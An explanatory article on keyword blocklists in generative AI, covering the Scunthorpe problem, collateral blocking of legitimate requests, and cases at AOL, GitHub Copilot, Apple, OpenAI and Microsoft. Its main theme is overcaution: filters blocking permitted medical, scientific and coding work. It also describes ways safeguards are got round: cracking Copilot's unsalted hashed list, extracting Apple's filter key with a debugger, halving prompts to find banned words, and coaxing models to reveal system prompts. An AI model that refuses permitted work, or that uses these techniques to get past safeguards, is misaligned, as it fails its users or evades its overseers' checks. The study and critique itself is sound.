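# Keyword blocklists in generative AI and the legitimate content they block

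## What a keyword blocklist is, and what the Scunthorpe problem showed

A keyword blocklist is a list of words, phrases or text patterns that trigger a block whenever they appear, whatthe text means. Companies that run chatbots, image generators and coding assistants use such lists to stop requests or answers they do not want, such as sexual pictures or instructions for violence. Online services were already using lists of banned words to screen chat rooms, sign-up forms and e-mail in the 1990s, and many of the faults of today's lists first appeared there.

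A keyword blocklist works by comparing characters. Suppose the operator of an image generator bans the words "nude", "naked" and "breast", and a nurse types "Draw a diagram of a breast self-examination for a clinic leaflet." The program puts the sentence into lower case, splits it into words and looks up each one in turn. When it reaches "breast", it stops and returns a refusal. A human reader would understand the picture's purpose from "clinic" and "leaflet", but the program stops before those words and could not have used them as context anyway. If someone else types "Draw a woman with no clothes on," the program passes the request to the model because none of those words is on the list.

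The nurse has run into collateral blocking, in which a rule aimed at something else blocks legitimate content. Each instance is a false positive. If the operator forbids nudity, the second request is a miss, or false negative, because the filter lets prohibited content through. With the two correct results, there are four possible outcomes.

| | The filter blocks it | The filter lets it through |
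|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited content** | Correct block | Miss (false negative) |
| **Legitimate content** | Collateral blocking (false positive) | Correct pass |

Two ratios from this table describe a filter's performance. Precision is the share of blocked items that were actually prohibited, and recall is the share of prohibited items that the filter blocked. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 requests, 20 are prohibited. The list blocks 50 requests, including 15 of the 20 prohibited ones, so its recall is 75% and its precision is 30%. The filter wrongly blocked only 35 of the 980 legitimate requests, but those 35 made up 70% of everything it blocked. When prohibited requests are rare, even a low error rate on legitimate requests can mean that most blocked requests are legitimate.

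Adding a word to a blocklist can never lower recall, because it can only add blocks. Its effect on precision depends on who else uses the word. Vice's *Life on the Internet Is Hard When Your Last Name is ‘Butts’* gives an example from Michael Veale, a machine learning researcher at University College London. Some users had begun to write "Googles" or "Skypes" as code names for the groups they wanted to abuse. A platform that banned those words would block the abuse, but also a lot of ordinary discussion of the two products.

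Operators have sometimes openly defended filters with low precision. In 2004 Google's SafeSearch, an optional filter for search results, was hiding the Sussex Archaeological Society because of the last three letters of "Sussex". Google engineer Matt Cutts replied that the company sought "the best trade-off of precision, recall and safety", and that people who switched SafeSearch on were mostly content with a cautious setting (Smith, 2016, *What Made Scunthorpe Famous*). This defence is fair as far as the searchers are concerned, because they chose the filter and could turn it off, but it doesn't address the effect on the archaeologists, who had not chosen it.

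The usual alternative to a list is a semantic classifier, a model trained to assess text by its meaning in context and return a category or a risk score. Given the nurse's sentence, a good one would interpret "breast" alongside "self-examination" and "clinic" and score the request as harmless. Classifiers also produce false positives and misses, and the same two ratios measure them. In 2018, Veale told Vice he thought the technology was not yet good enough at reading context for this kind of work. Language models have since become much better at it, so operators now have an option that most of those in the cases below did not.

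### AOL and Scunthorpe

America Online (AOL), one of the largest internet providers of the 1990s, had trouble with its word list before the Scunthorpe incident. *AOL Censors Gay Video Titles, Finds "Buns" Acceptable but "Studs" Too Sleazy* (1995), an item in an American Civil Liberties Union newsletter, relays a Boston Globe report that AOL had banned the word "breast". The company had long screened "dirty words" from its public bulletin boards and chat groups. Breast cancer patients protested online for several days, and AOL agreed to reverse the ban. The filter had matched the word it was meant to match, but a large group of customers needed that word to discuss their illness.

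The case that gave the problem its name came a few months later. Computing specialists learned of it through the RISKS Digest (1996), a moderated online forum about computer failures. In the issue of 25 April, the moderator, Peter G. Neumann, summarised a message from Doug Blackie. Blackie had tried to register with AOL, giving his surname and his home town, Scunthorpe, an industrial town in the north of England. The registration program rejected the entry. After several discussions with AOL staff in Dublin, Blackie found that he could register if he spelled the town "Sconthorpe". AOL then announced that the town would be known by that name from then on. Blackie's message included an article on the affair from the Scunthorpe Evening Telegraph of 9 April.

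The second to fifth letters of "Scunthorpe" spell a vulgar English word for the female genitals, and the program searched for those letters wherever they appeared. According to the English Place-Name Society, the name appears in Domesday Book in 1086 as "Escumetorp" and means the outlying farmstead of a man with the Norse name Skúma. The vulgar word is there by accident, since its first three letters come from "Skúma" and its fourth from "thorp", the farmstead. People have called this kind of failure the Scunthorpe problem ever since, meaning that a filter blocks an innocent word or name because it happens to contain a banned string.

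Later retellings somewhat exaggerate the incident and make AOL look somewhat worse. Vice reports that for a brief period none of the town's 80,000 or so inhabitants could register, and that AOL renamed the town rather than fix the problem. The summary in the RISKS Digest documents one man's refusal. Anyone else who typed the name correctly would presumably have been refused too, but that doesn't tell us how many people tried. Smith, using a reproduction of the newspaper article, quotes AOL's spokeswoman as saying that the company had renamed the town "in order not to cause offense", but also reports her saying that technicians in Britain and America were working to remove the block. The new spelling therefore looks like a stopgap, though a strange one, because AOL found it quicker to change a town's name in its records than to take a string off a list or make an exception for one place.

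Readers of the RISKS Digest pointed out a fault in the stopgap in the issue of 29 April. Flavian Wallis observed that changing the "u" to "o" had replaced an embedded English vulgarity with a French one of the same meaning. Jack Campin added that the "am" in "America" is the equivalent word in Turkish, and jokingly suggested that the company might become "Omerica On-Line". The same problem affects any list that a company applies across countries. The people who write it know the obscenities of only one or two languages, so the list will block innocent strings in some places and allow offensive ones in others.

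Two other comments from that exchange are still relevant. Rob Kling, a member of the Association for Computing Machinery's committee on computers and public policy, wrote that AOL's willingness "to excise identities" for the sake of decency raised "big issues of genuine decency". He guessed that some people might even have Scunthorpe as a surname. Philip Overy wrote that a message can contain a threat, a libel or a swindle, and that AOL was not protecting its customers from any of these larger problems. A list of vulgar words cannot detect a politely worded fraud.

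### Four later cases

In the case of the town itself, the Scunthorpe problem may well have been a beginner's mistake that a competent programmer could have fixed quickly. *Taboo toponymy*, a post on the linguists' blog Language Log, notes that automated searching works either on whole words or, "much more dangerously", on strings inside words. A search for whole words would have let Scunthorpe through, but it would not fix several of the faults recorded later.

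Keyword blocklists can also reject people's surnames. In 2018 the sports writer Natalie Weiner posted a picture of her failed attempt to open an account on MaxPreps, a high school sports website, which had detected "offensive language" in the last-name field. Hundreds of people replied, many with similar stories, and Vice names several of them. Kyle Medick and Arun Dikshit have surnames that contain a banned string, as Scunthorpe does. James Butts's surname is identical to a vulgar word, so a filter that matched only whole words would still block it. Clark Aycock had needed the computing staff at one job to write a special rule so that the mail server would stop rejecting his e-mails as pornographic spam. His colleagues could change the filter, but someone filling in a form on a stranger's website usually has nobody to ask.

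Some filters rewrite the text and let it through. This can do more harm than a refusal because the change may go unnoticed. In an early case, people rather than software made the changes. The administration of Carnegie Mellon University once ordered its computer centre to rename "finger", a standard command on the network of the time. Jim Horning wrote in the RISKS Digest that the staff changed it to "where" and, on their own initiative, changed the name of a colleague, Paul Hilfinger, to "Paul Hilwhere". Hilfinger kept the new name for a while as a gentle protest.

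In 2008, OneNewsNow, the news site of the American Family Association, a conservative Christian group, automatically replaced "gay" with "homosexual" in the agency stories it carried. When the Associated Press reported on a race run by the sprinter Tyson Gay, the site told its readers, as Smith quotes it, that "Homosexual pulled way up, way too soon" in the opening heat. The program matched a whole word and applied its rule correctly, but the rule did not distinguish the surname from the adjective. Blocking the article would at least have prompted an editor to check it, but the site published the altered version as the agency's reporting, with a false statement in it.

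The best-documented case is the Society of Vertebrate Paleontology's annual conference in October 2020, which was held online because of the pandemic, with attendees typing their questions to speakers. Thomas Holtz, a *Tyrannosaurus rex* expert at the University of Maryland, typed the name of the Hell Creek Formation, the Montana rocks that contain the remains of North America's last giant dinosaurs. Smithsonian Magazine reports that it appeared in the chat as "**** Creek Formation". Holtz described this on Twitter, and colleagues began to share other blocked words they had found. Vice's *A Profanity Filter Banned the Word ‘Bone’ at a Paleontology Conference* reports that "bone" and "sexual" were also blocked, and the Deccan Herald lists "knob", "pubis", "penetrate" and "stream". The list had come with the software, so attendees had to work out what was on it by trial and error.

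That last circumstance explains most of what went wrong. Stephanie Drumheller, a palaeontologist at the University of Tennessee, said in a Reddit discussion quoted by IFLScience that the platform was apparently set up for business and industry meetings and came with a "pre-packaged naughty-word-filter". This was not the effect named in the title of Language Log's *The Scunthorpe effect rides again*, because the banned string was not hidden inside a longer word. The filter blocked the whole word "bone", which the palaeontologists were using literally. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020) says that words like "bone" or "hell" might be appropriate to block somewhere else. This seems right, because a list's precision depends on who is using the platform. If people at a sales meeting type "bone" only to make lewd jokes, banning it there blocks nothing legitimate. When the same list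 is applied to a society of people who study skeletons, nearly every block is a false positive.

The conference filter also blocked "Wang" but let "Johnson" pass, which would be hard to defend in any setting. Both are slang for the penis and both are common surnames, but Wang is a Chinese one. One Foot Tsunami's *That Profanity Filter Stinks* (2020), a post on a personal blog, points out the difference and calls it racism. Whoever compiled the list may never have thought about it, but the block affects people named Wang either way.

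The fourth case occurred on Twitter in May 2020. Dominic Cummings, chief adviser to the British prime minister, had dominated the country's political news for almost a week, yet his name was missing from the site's list of trending topics. A Guardian report, which Language Log reproduces in part, traced this to an anti-pornography filter. Misspellings such as #cummnings and #dominiccummigs still trended. Both contain "cum", the string a reader would suspect, so the filter evidently banned a longer string, which a single typo could break. The filter didn't strictly miss anything, because the misspelled names weren't prohibited content. But users had evaded it by accident, which suggests that it would do poorly against people who tried to evade it.

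Filters were still blocking Scunthorpe's name twenty years later. In 2016, the band October Drift could mention a concert there on Facebook but could not pay to promote the post. The band told The Independent, in *Facebook bans users from promoting posts with the word ‘Scunthorpe’ in them*, that Facebook tended to reverse the decision on appeal, but for last-minute posts the answer usually came after the concert. The band mentioned the filter in every appeal, but the block remained. When an appeal corrects one decision without changing the rule, the next person affected has to appeal too.

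### What differs in generative AI

In all these cases the filter examined text that already existed, such as the town's name on the form or the question about Hell Creek in the chat box. Anyone could look at the blocked text and say whether the block was a mistake.

A filter on requests to a generative model is different because the picture or answer the operator wants to prevent does not exist yet, so the filter has to use the words in the request to predict the result. Companies that banned anatomical terms from their image generators in 2023 assumed that requests with those terms would produce prohibited pictures often enough to justify refusing them all. Whether such an assumption is right depends partly on the users, as it did at the conference, and partly on the model. A model trained never to draw nudity will return something harmless even to a crude request, so the ban prevents nothing.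 A less restrained model may produce a nude from a prompt about a beach that contains no listed word. The same prompt can also give an acceptable picture on one run and an unacceptable one on the next. When the company replaces the model, the list's error rates can change even if the list stays the same.

Filtering text is also difficult because people often ask a model to work with material that contains an alarming word. They may want an insult translated or a court judgment on a rape case summarised. In other requests, the word is technical jargon. A programmer who asks how to "kill an orphaned child process" is using standard terms for stopping a program that another program started and left running. In each case, a filter can infer very little about the answer from the alarming word.

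Collateral blocking also becomes harder to detect. Doug Blackie could point to Scunthorpe on a map to show that the filter was wrong, but when a filter refuses an image prompt, neither the user nor the operator has a picture to examine. They therefore can't tell which row of the table the refusal belongs in. To find out, somebody has to run the refused prompt anyway and look at the result.

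## Deciding where the list acts and what happens on a match

The nurse who wanted a diagram also needs text for the leaflet, and asks a chatbot to "write a short leaflet on breast self-examination". The company that runs this chatbot has banned the word "breast" too. Depending on where in the system the company has put its list, the nurse could get a refusal, half a leaflet, or a complete leaflet that never names the body part it is about.

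### One request, four places for a list

The company can check the request before the model answers. If this prompt filter finds a banned word, it returns a refusal. The check costs almost nothing, since a computer can look up a few words in a list of thousands in far less than a millisecond, and the company doesn't pay to run the model on requests it blocks.

With each new message, a chatbot normally sends the model the whole conversation so far and any attached documents. If the filter checks all of that text, one listed word in an attached report can block every later message. If it checks only the newest message, a user can avoid the filter by putting the prohibited text in an attachment.

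A prompt filter also has to predict the output from the request, and OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which describes the image generator's risks and safeguards, shows how inaccurate that prediction can be. To train a classifier to recognise racy pictures, OpenAI first labelled each training picture according to whether a text classifier had judged its prompt unsafe. Some "unsafe" prompts had produced harmless pictures, so the labels were unreliable. OpenAI then corrected them with software that examined the pictures themselves. On one test set, the retrained classifier wrongly flagged 9.6% of harmless pictures, down from 16.9%, and still caught about 87% of the racy ones. A word list would presumably have produced worse labels than the trained text classifier did.

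A company can also apply the list while the model is writing, by banning tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and a language model produces text one token at a time. At each step, the model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities by dividing each token's e^z by the sum of e^z over the vocabulary, then picks a token according to those probabilities. To ban a token, the company sets its score to minus infinity before the conversion, which makes its probability zero and raises all the others in proportion.

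Suppose the model has written "Once a month, examine each" and gives "breast" a probability of 80%, "side" 8% and "one" 4%. If "breast" is banned, "side" rises to 40% and "one" to 20%. The nurse gets a fluent leaflet about examining each side, with no sign that anything is missing. The ban adds hardly any computing time, but the company needs access to the scores. If it rents the model from a supplier, it has that access only if the supplier provides a setting for it.

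Token bans are difficult because of the way models split text. A single word can have separate tokens for "breast", "breast" with a space in front, "Breast" and "breasts", and the company has to ban each of them. The model can still spell the word out from smaller pieces, such as "bre" and "ast". To prevent that, the software has to track the preceding tokens and ban "ast" only directly after "bre", by which point the model has already written "bre" and has to finish the word some other way. Banning a fragment everywhere brings back the Scunthorpe problem. If a model writes "assess" as "ass" plus "ess", a ban on the first piece also blocks "assess". Different models also split words differently, so the company has to rebuild the ban when it changes models.

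An output filter checks the model's answer before the user sees it, so it can catch words that the user never typed. If the nurse had asked for a leaflet "on checking yourself for lumps", a prompt filter would have let the request pass, but an output filter would have blocked the answer. The company then pays for an answer that it throws away. Most chatbots display an answer while the model is still writing it, so the company must either hold the text back until the check is complete, which keeps the user waiting, or check the text as it arrives and cut the answer off partway if a word matches.

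A list is also more likely to block a long answer by mistake. If a listed word appears in a harmless context once in every 10,000 words, the list will wrongly block about one in 1,000 requests of ten words, but about one in 20 answers of 500 words.

A word list can't match pictures, but it can match text derived from them. According to the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI checks the frames of each generated video along with audio transcripts and written scene descriptions. It uses trained models for this, but a word list could also be applied to the transcripts and descriptions.

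OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for the image generator ChatGPT Images 2.0 measures how much checking the output adds to checking the prompt, again using trained models for both checks. In the standard mode, OpenAI generated 3,112 pictures from prompts designed to break its rules, and an automated grader judged 685 of them to be violations. The prompt check alone would have caught 77.2% of these, the image check alone 87.3%, and the two together 96.1%. In "thinking" mode, where the model reasons before it draws, a much smaller share of the pictures broke the rules, but the prompt check caught only 47.8% of those that did. So even a classifier that takes account of meaning missed roughly a quarter to a half of the violations when it had only the text of the request. The prompt check was still useful, because in the standard mode it caught 60 violations that the image check missed.

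Finally, the company can put "do not use the word *breast*" in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. A capable model might write about "the chest", or tell the nurse that it has to avoid the usual term. The company could even add "except in medical advice", an exception that a program comparing characters could not apply. But the model can ignore the instruction, and a persistent user may persuade it to do so. A long list also takes up space in every request, and users often manage to get a model to repeat its instructions, including the list.

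Instructions that have become public tend to name categories and let the model decide which words belong in them. Willison (2024) reproduces one from Apple's software that told a model to label each image request "Safe" or "Unsafe" and list the categories it violated. One category was "Offensive words", but the instruction did not list the words.

### GitHub Copilot's hashed list

GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, had a blocklist that stopped it from responding to input that contained a listed term and from producing output that contained one. In 2021 Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, a computer scientist at New York University, found that the product came with 1,170 listed words in coded form. According to NYU's *Banned*, the list included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist" as well as offensive terms.

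GitHub had stored hashes in place of the words. A hash is a number that a fixed calculation produces from a piece of text. To check a word, the program hashes it and looks for the result among the stored numbers. Dolan-Gavitt (2021) set out the calculation in *JtR cracker for Copilot slur list hash format*, a tool for decoding the list. The calculation starts from 352,960,512. For each letter, it multiplies the running total by 33, keeps the last 32 binary digits, and combines them with the letter's character code by "exclusive or", which gives a 1 wherever two binary digits differ. The string "xxx", one of the tool's test cases, takes the total to 3,057,762,424, then 2,121,912,064, then 1,303,621,496. If "xxx" were on the list, the file would store it as the last of these numbers.

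Hashing hid the slurs from anyone who happened to open the file, but it did little to stop someone who wanted to read the list. Secure password systems add a random value, called a salt, to each password before hashing it, and they use a deliberately slow hash function. GitHub's scheme used a very fast hash with no salt, so anyone could hash a dictionary in moments and see which entries matched.

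Dolan-Gavitt, posting as moyix, wrote a second program to find words that aren't in any dictionary by trying every eleven-letter string against a given hash. There are about 3.7 quadrillion such strings and only 4.3 billion possible hashes, so about 850,000 strings match each hash on average, and a person has to pick out the one that looks like a real term. One reader replied with a shortcut that did the eleven-letter search in about a minute on an ordinary processor.

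Hashing also affects how a filter can match. The hash of "Scunthorpe" does not contain the hash of the vulgar word inside it, so a program that hashes whole words cannot match a listed word inside a longer one, as AOL's filter did. An unlisted word could share a hash with a listed one, but with 1,170 entries the odds for any given word are about one in 3.7 million. Copilot blocked legitimate content because of the words GitHub had chosen.

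Dolan-Gavitt told NYU that the method was "really just a list of bad words", and that some entries seemed intended more to avoid embarrassment than to protect users. Avoiding embarrassment may have been a sensible aim for a new product in 2021. An offensive suggestion about Israelis or Palestinians could have spread across the internet the same day, while a programmer who got no suggestion could still type the line by hand.

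Blocking a word causes more trouble for people who need it all day. In *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, a discussion on GitHub's forum, a user complained that Copilot stopped working on code containing "gender" or "sex", and called this a bug because it was unexpected and undocumented. Someone in the fashion industry replied that age and gender were integral to the data they worked with and "entirely apolitical". Another participant suggested prefixing such names with "x_". That might get past the filter, but it would make the program's variable names worse.

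The most informative evidence comes from *GitHub Copilot seem hesitant?* (zibowangkangyu), a post by a blogger who writes software in the statistical language R. The blogger started with a small table of Canadian cities, with columns for population, age, income and several percentages, then began writing functions to extract one column each. Copilot completed the functions for population, age and income. For the percentage of immigrants, it stalled three times, each time where the next word should have been "immigrant" or "immigrants". It worked again for the university-educated, then stalled at "transgender". To check whether Copilot had simply seen little code about such topics, the blogger also tried the percentage of data scientists, an even rarer subject, and Copilot completed that function without trouble.

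In the R test, Copilot seems to have dropped only suggestions that would have contained a listed word. The column names "immigrant_percent" and "transgender_percent" were in the file from the start, and Copilot went on making suggestions below them. A filter that rejected any prompt with a listed word should have stopped its suggestions for the whole file, which is closer to what the user in the GitHub discussion described. The test cannot rule out another cause, such as over-refusal, in which a trained model declines a harmless request, and the blogger did not claim certainty.

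Outsiders can't easily tell whether the behaviour persists. *Open Source AI Editor* (2025), a post by the VS Code team, announced that the code for inline suggestions was now open source and that the editor's old Copilot extension would disappear by early 2026. Anyone can search the new code for a word list, but a filter on GitHub's servers would not show up there.

GitHub's documentation from the summer of 2026 does not settle the question either. The *Application card* for inline suggestions states that filters block "harmful or offensive content" in suggestions, and that the system prompt instructs the model to refuse requests that may breach policy. The *Application card* for Copilot Chat, the conversational version, says only that it "may include a content filtering system". Neither card mentions or rules out a word list. A programmer who needs to know can repeat the R test with the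 column names that matter to them. The test takes a few minutes and shows what Copilot does now, but not why.

### Apple's override files

Apple's lists are more elaborate. In June 2025 a programmer using the name BlueFalconHD published decrypted filter files from Apple Intelligence, the generative features on Apple's phones and computers. Apple had encrypted the files, but its safety checks ran on the device and needed the key there. According to *apple_generative_model_safety_decrypted*, SourcePulse's summary of the project, the programmer got the key by attaching a debugger, a tool for inspecting running software, to the process that ran the checks.

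SourcePulse describes three types of rule. A "reject" rule blocks any text containing a given phrase. A "remove" rule deletes the phrase and lets the rest through. A "regexReject" rule blocks text that fits a pattern, so one rule can cover several spellings. Other rules replace text, some of them to correct the capitalization of Apple's product names. Apple sorted the rules by region, language and evidently feature, since one file's name refers to denied output from a programming assistant.

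This arrangement has an advantage over Copilot's single list. Apple could ban a phrase from suggested e-mail replies, where the machine writes on the user's behalf, and still allow it in a summary of a news article. It could also correct a misspelt brand name without refusing anything, a task well suited to comparing characters.

The regional versions were less well adapted. In a Tildes forum discussion titled *Decrypted Apple Intelligence safety filters*, a reader named tibpoe noticed that the American list for suggested e-mail replies banned "black americans", "white people" and "illegal immigrant", and that the Danish list banned the same phrases in Danish. Tibpoe had expected terms from Danish arguments, such as "migrant" or "gypsy", and concluded that Apple mainly wanted to avoid attention from the American media. That may be right, but translating an existing list is also cheaper than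 writing a new one for each country.

### Word lists in OpenAI's system cards

OpenAI's system cards give word lists less and less prominence. The 2023 DALL·E 3 card listed "textual blocklists across a variety of categories" among several safeguards, along with ChatGPT's refusals, classifiers on prompts and images, and automatic prompt rewriting. After an early trial, OpenAI extended its blocklist of public figures. It also added an image classifier because the model occasionally drew famous people the prompt had not named, which no check on the prompt could have prevented.

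OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024) still listed blocklists, in almost the same words, for the company's first public video generator. It also noted that because a video takes several seconds to generate, OpenAI could run a language model over the request in the meantime without making the user wait longer. A word list's speed matters much less in a product like that than in a chat or a code editor.

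The September 2025 card for Sora 2 mentions blocklists only in passing, as something OpenAI tuned after testers attacked the system. The April 2026 card for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes classifiers and a reasoning model that monitors inputs and outputs, but does not mention word lists. OpenAI may still use some, since a system card does not list every safeguard.

### What to do on a match

Refusing is the simplest response, and the user at least knows that something has happened. An operator can soften it by letting some people turn the filter off. Microsoft allows this in Copilot Chat, a different product from GitHub's, for users whose administrator has enabled the option. Its examples of suitable uses include legal review and law enforcement. That filter covers harmful content in general, but the same arrangement would suit a word list, so that a hospital, for example, could switch off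 the ban on "breast" for its nurses.

Deleting the word without comment is riskier. Under a "remove" rule, "Examine each breast once a month" becomes "Examine each once a month". A reader will spot that gap, but might miss one in a contract or a dosage instruction. When Copilot found a match, it offered nothing and gave no reason, which did less damage to the text but left users wondering whether the program had broken.

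An output filter that checks text as it streams can cut an answer off when a blocked word appears, as ChatGPT did in 2024 when it reached certain people's names. The user gets an unfinished answer and can often guess the blocked word from where the text stops. Holding the text back until the check is complete avoids both problems but delays the answer.

Suspending an account requires much better evidence than a single match. If every match in the first section's set of 1,000 requests had come from a different person and led to a suspension, 35 of the 50 suspended users would have done nothing wrong. Waiting for repeated matches only partly helps, because some legitimate users are wrongly matched far more often than others. A nurse who writes about breast cancer will trigger the same rule every working day and look like a persistent offender.

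The companies' own descriptions suggest they are more cautious than that. OpenAI uses both automated systems and human reviewers to look for misuse of its image generator in biology, and suspends some accounts when it finds a continuing pattern of misuse. For Sora, OpenAI promised to notify users who broke its guidelines and let them give their side.

Rewriting the text keeps a conversation going. Roblox, a games platform with many young users, used to replace forbidden chat messages with a row of hash signs. In *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility* (March 2026), the company announced that an AI system would now rephrase profanity, so that "Hurry tf up!" might reach the other players as "Hurry up!". A player who receives only hash signs may miss a warning about a monster.

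OneNewsNow's software also rewrote text when it renamed Tyson Gay, but without notifying anyone. Roblox notifies everyone in the chat that it has rephrased a message, and shows the sender what was not allowed. The original still counts as a violation, and players who keep swearing face the same penalties as before. Roblox introduced the feature only for chat inside games, between age-checked users in similar age groups and their approved contacts. The notice makes a mistaken rewrite much easier to correct, because the sender can see it and explain. But it doesn't prevent the penalty, so a player whose surname sounds like a swear word could still collect violations even though other players see only a rewritten version of the name.

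An image generator can rewrite a user's prompt, and the user may not notice. ChatGPT rewrote requests before passing them to DALL·E 3, partly to remove the names of public figures. The Decoder's *Prompt transformation makes ChatGPT OpenAI's covert moderator for DALL-E 3* objects to the secrecy in its title. In a test with 500 synthetic prompts, OpenAI's blocklists, rewriting and output classifier together reduced pictures of public figures to zero. But OpenAI acknowledged that rewriting could change what a user meant, and early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none.

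The remaining option is to send each match to a semantic classifier for a second check. When the list finds "breast" in the nurse's request, the classifier can clear it. In the 1,000 hypothetical requests, this slower model would have to process only the 50 matches, and it could clear most of the 35 legitimate ones. It could not catch the five prohibited requests that the list had missed, because it would never receive them. The second check raises precision and leaves recall unchanged, or slightly lower if the classifier wrongly clears a prohibited request.

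Roblox avoids this by sending its largest models the cases its smaller ones are uncertain about, whether or not a listed word appears. The small models are fast and good at finding forbidden words but poor at reasoning, and the large ones are too slow to check every message. Roblox reports that the combination is better at handling letters replaced by numbers or symbols, and that it reduced misses by a factor of 20 in one category, the sharing or soliciting of personal information. Roblox gives no figure for legitimate messages blocked.

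### Telling users which word was at fault

On 23 March 2023, a user of Adobe's image generator Firefly asked for a word made of colourful teddy plush and received a message about the guidelines. Asking for fur worked, but did not produce the picture the user wanted. The request that followed, *Show words omitted from prompt or violates content guidelines* (2023), asked Adobe to tell users which words were
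 omitted or broke the guidelines. It has drawn 124 replies and nearly 39,000 views, and Adobe's forum still shows it as open for voting.

Users wanted to know which word was blocked so that they could fix the prompt. One user, whose request for "Dumb people reading" had failed, asked for the whole list to make fewer mistakes. Another participant thought Firefly was right to reject "dumb" as an insult to disabled people. They could argue about the rule because they had guessed which word triggered it. In another exchange, a user reported that Firefly had censored "bread". A volunteer replied that "full loaf of white bread" worked and asked for the full prompt. Another word, or the picture itself, may have caused the block, but neither of them could find out.

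The thread contains only a second-hand account of Adobe's reason for keeping the words secret. According to one subscriber, the company had said that users who knew the restricted words would find other ways to get what they wanted. This reasoning has some merit, since evaders could use a published list to see exactly which words to misspell.

The secrecy does little to stop people who try to find the banned words, though. If a sixteen-word prompt contains one banned word, a user can find it in four more attempts by submitting half of the remaining words each time. OpenAI hired outside testers to attack Sora, and over many attempts they worked out which words triggered its safeguards, then rephrased their prompts. Honest users can run the same search, but most won't bother, and on a platform that counts matches as violations, searching could put their accounts at risk.

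A filter can name the matched word without revealing the rest of the list. Someone trying to evade the filter then learns one word per attempt, which is little more than they could already learn by trial and error, while a nurse whose prompt was blocked can see at once that "breast" is the problem. In some cases, confirming the block might itself do harm, such as when a company has blocked a private person's name for legal reasons.

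This kind of explanation is easier to give with a word list than with the systems that are replacing word lists. A match on a list always identifies the exact word that triggered it, whereas a classifier returns a category or a score, and there may be no single word responsible. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a programmer asked for errors that said what had crossed the line, "so we are not guessing". A respondent apologised, promised fewer false positives and offered a more permissive setting for tasks such as summarising news articles.

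## Choosing which words go on the list

Somebody decided that the nurse's image generator should refuse the word "breast". They may have copied the word from another company's list, added it after a newspaper printed an embarrassing picture, or needed it to reach the number of words a regulator required. They may also have counted requests and found that it appeared more often in bad ones than in good ones. How a word was chosen matters to anyone judging the list later, because each method introduces its own kind of mistake.

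### Copying another company's list

Many operators start from an existing list. The palaeontologists' profanity filter came with their conference software, and the researchers who cleaned C4, a huge collection of web pages for training language models, used a word list that someone else had posted online. Copying saves time, and it is easy to assume that someone chose the words on an old list carefully.

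Citizen Lab's *Engrave Danger* (2021) shows that a blocklist can include unhelpful words along with useful ones. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, studied the filter that Apple applies when customers order a message engraved on an iPad or an AirTag. The service involves no generative AI, but its filter is an ordinary keyword blocklist. The group gathered 505,902 terms from the blocklists of Chinese chat apps, games and streaming services and from open-source projects, then submitted them to Apple's website for each of six regions. Whenever Apple refused an engraving, a program trimmed characters from it until only the banned term remained. This produced 1,105 rules, of which 1,045 applied in mainland China.

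Some of the rules made no sense for engravings. One banned the web address of a South Korean singer's fan forum, which had been offline since 2005. Others banned curses against the "GM", or game master, who supervises players in an online game. Ten banned names with the surname Zhang, most of which had no political significance that Citizen Lab could find, so a customer named Zhang Hong could not have had that name engraved on an iPad.

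Citizen Lab found the curses and the defunct fan forum in a list from a mobile game by the Chinese company NetEase, and the ten Zhangs in a list that came with Sina Show, a live-streaming program. In both lists, Apple's terms appeared in long, nearly unbroken runs. The group compares this to throwing 50 dice and getting 50 sixes, a chance of about 1 in 10^39. The comparison is too strong, because dice are independent, while neighbouring entries on a blocklist often concern the same subject. Two companies that ban insults will share some runs by chance, but they are unlikely to both think of the same defunct forum. Apple may have copied these lists or related ones, and Citizen Lab leaves both possibilities open.

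Horvath (2021), Apple's chief privacy officer, replied that the company had no single global list, relied largely on manual curation, and had involved no third parties or government agencies. The letter also mentions "information from a range of sources", which could include a list downloaded from the internet. Both accounts may therefore be true, since an Apple employee could have picked the terms by hand from other companies' lists without checking them very closely.

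Apple also seems to have copied from itself, shortening its list for mainland China to make the lists for Hong Kong and Taiwan. Every Chinese-language rule for Taiwan also applied in Hong Kong, and every one for Hong Kong also applied in mainland China. Of the 458 political terms that Apple banned on the mainland, 174 were banned in Hong Kong and 29 in Taiwan. The Hong Kong and Taiwan lists also included some terms in simplified characters, which Apple wouldn't engrave there anyway. These rules are much easier to explain as leftovers from the mainland list than as deliberate additions to a shorter one. Apple's list for Taiwan stopped customers from engraving "Chairman Mao" or "Falun Gong", the name of a religious group banned in China, although Citizen Lab knew of no law requiring this.

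Combining lists can also give odd results. Apple applied its American, British and French lists to Canadian customers. Only the French list contained "Nazi", so Apple refused the word in Canada but accepted it in the United States.

Entries copied from another list usually come without the reasons for them. The next maintainer can't tell whether a term still stops anything, and may well keep it just in case. An operator can avoid much of this by writing next to each entry what it is supposed to prevent, and deleting any entry whose purpose nobody can identify.

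### Adding words after bad publicity

In December 2023 Shane Jones, an AI engineer at Microsoft, reported internally that its image generator, Copilot Designer, produced disturbing pictures. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI, whose DALL·E 3 model the tool used. In March 2024 Jones wrote to Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, and shared the letters with CNBC. According to Stuff (2024), which summarises CNBC's reporting, the tool had combined "demons and monsters" with terms from the abortion debate, and had drawn teenagers with assault rifles and sexualised pictures of women in violent scenes.

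Within days Microsoft was blocking the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. Stuff tried them and got a refusal citing the company's Responsible AI guidelines. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* reports that the misspelling "pro choce" also no longer worked.

None of these phrases describes a forbidden picture. Someone who types "pro choice" or "pro life" may want a placard for a march, and it was the model that added the demons. But a blocklist can only block words, so when a critic publishes prompts that produce bad images, the quickest visible response is to ban those prompts. Anyone who repeats the critic's test then gets a refusal, while other prompts can still produce similar pictures. The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) notes that violent car-crash scenes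 were still a problem after the change, and Stuff could still get questionable images.

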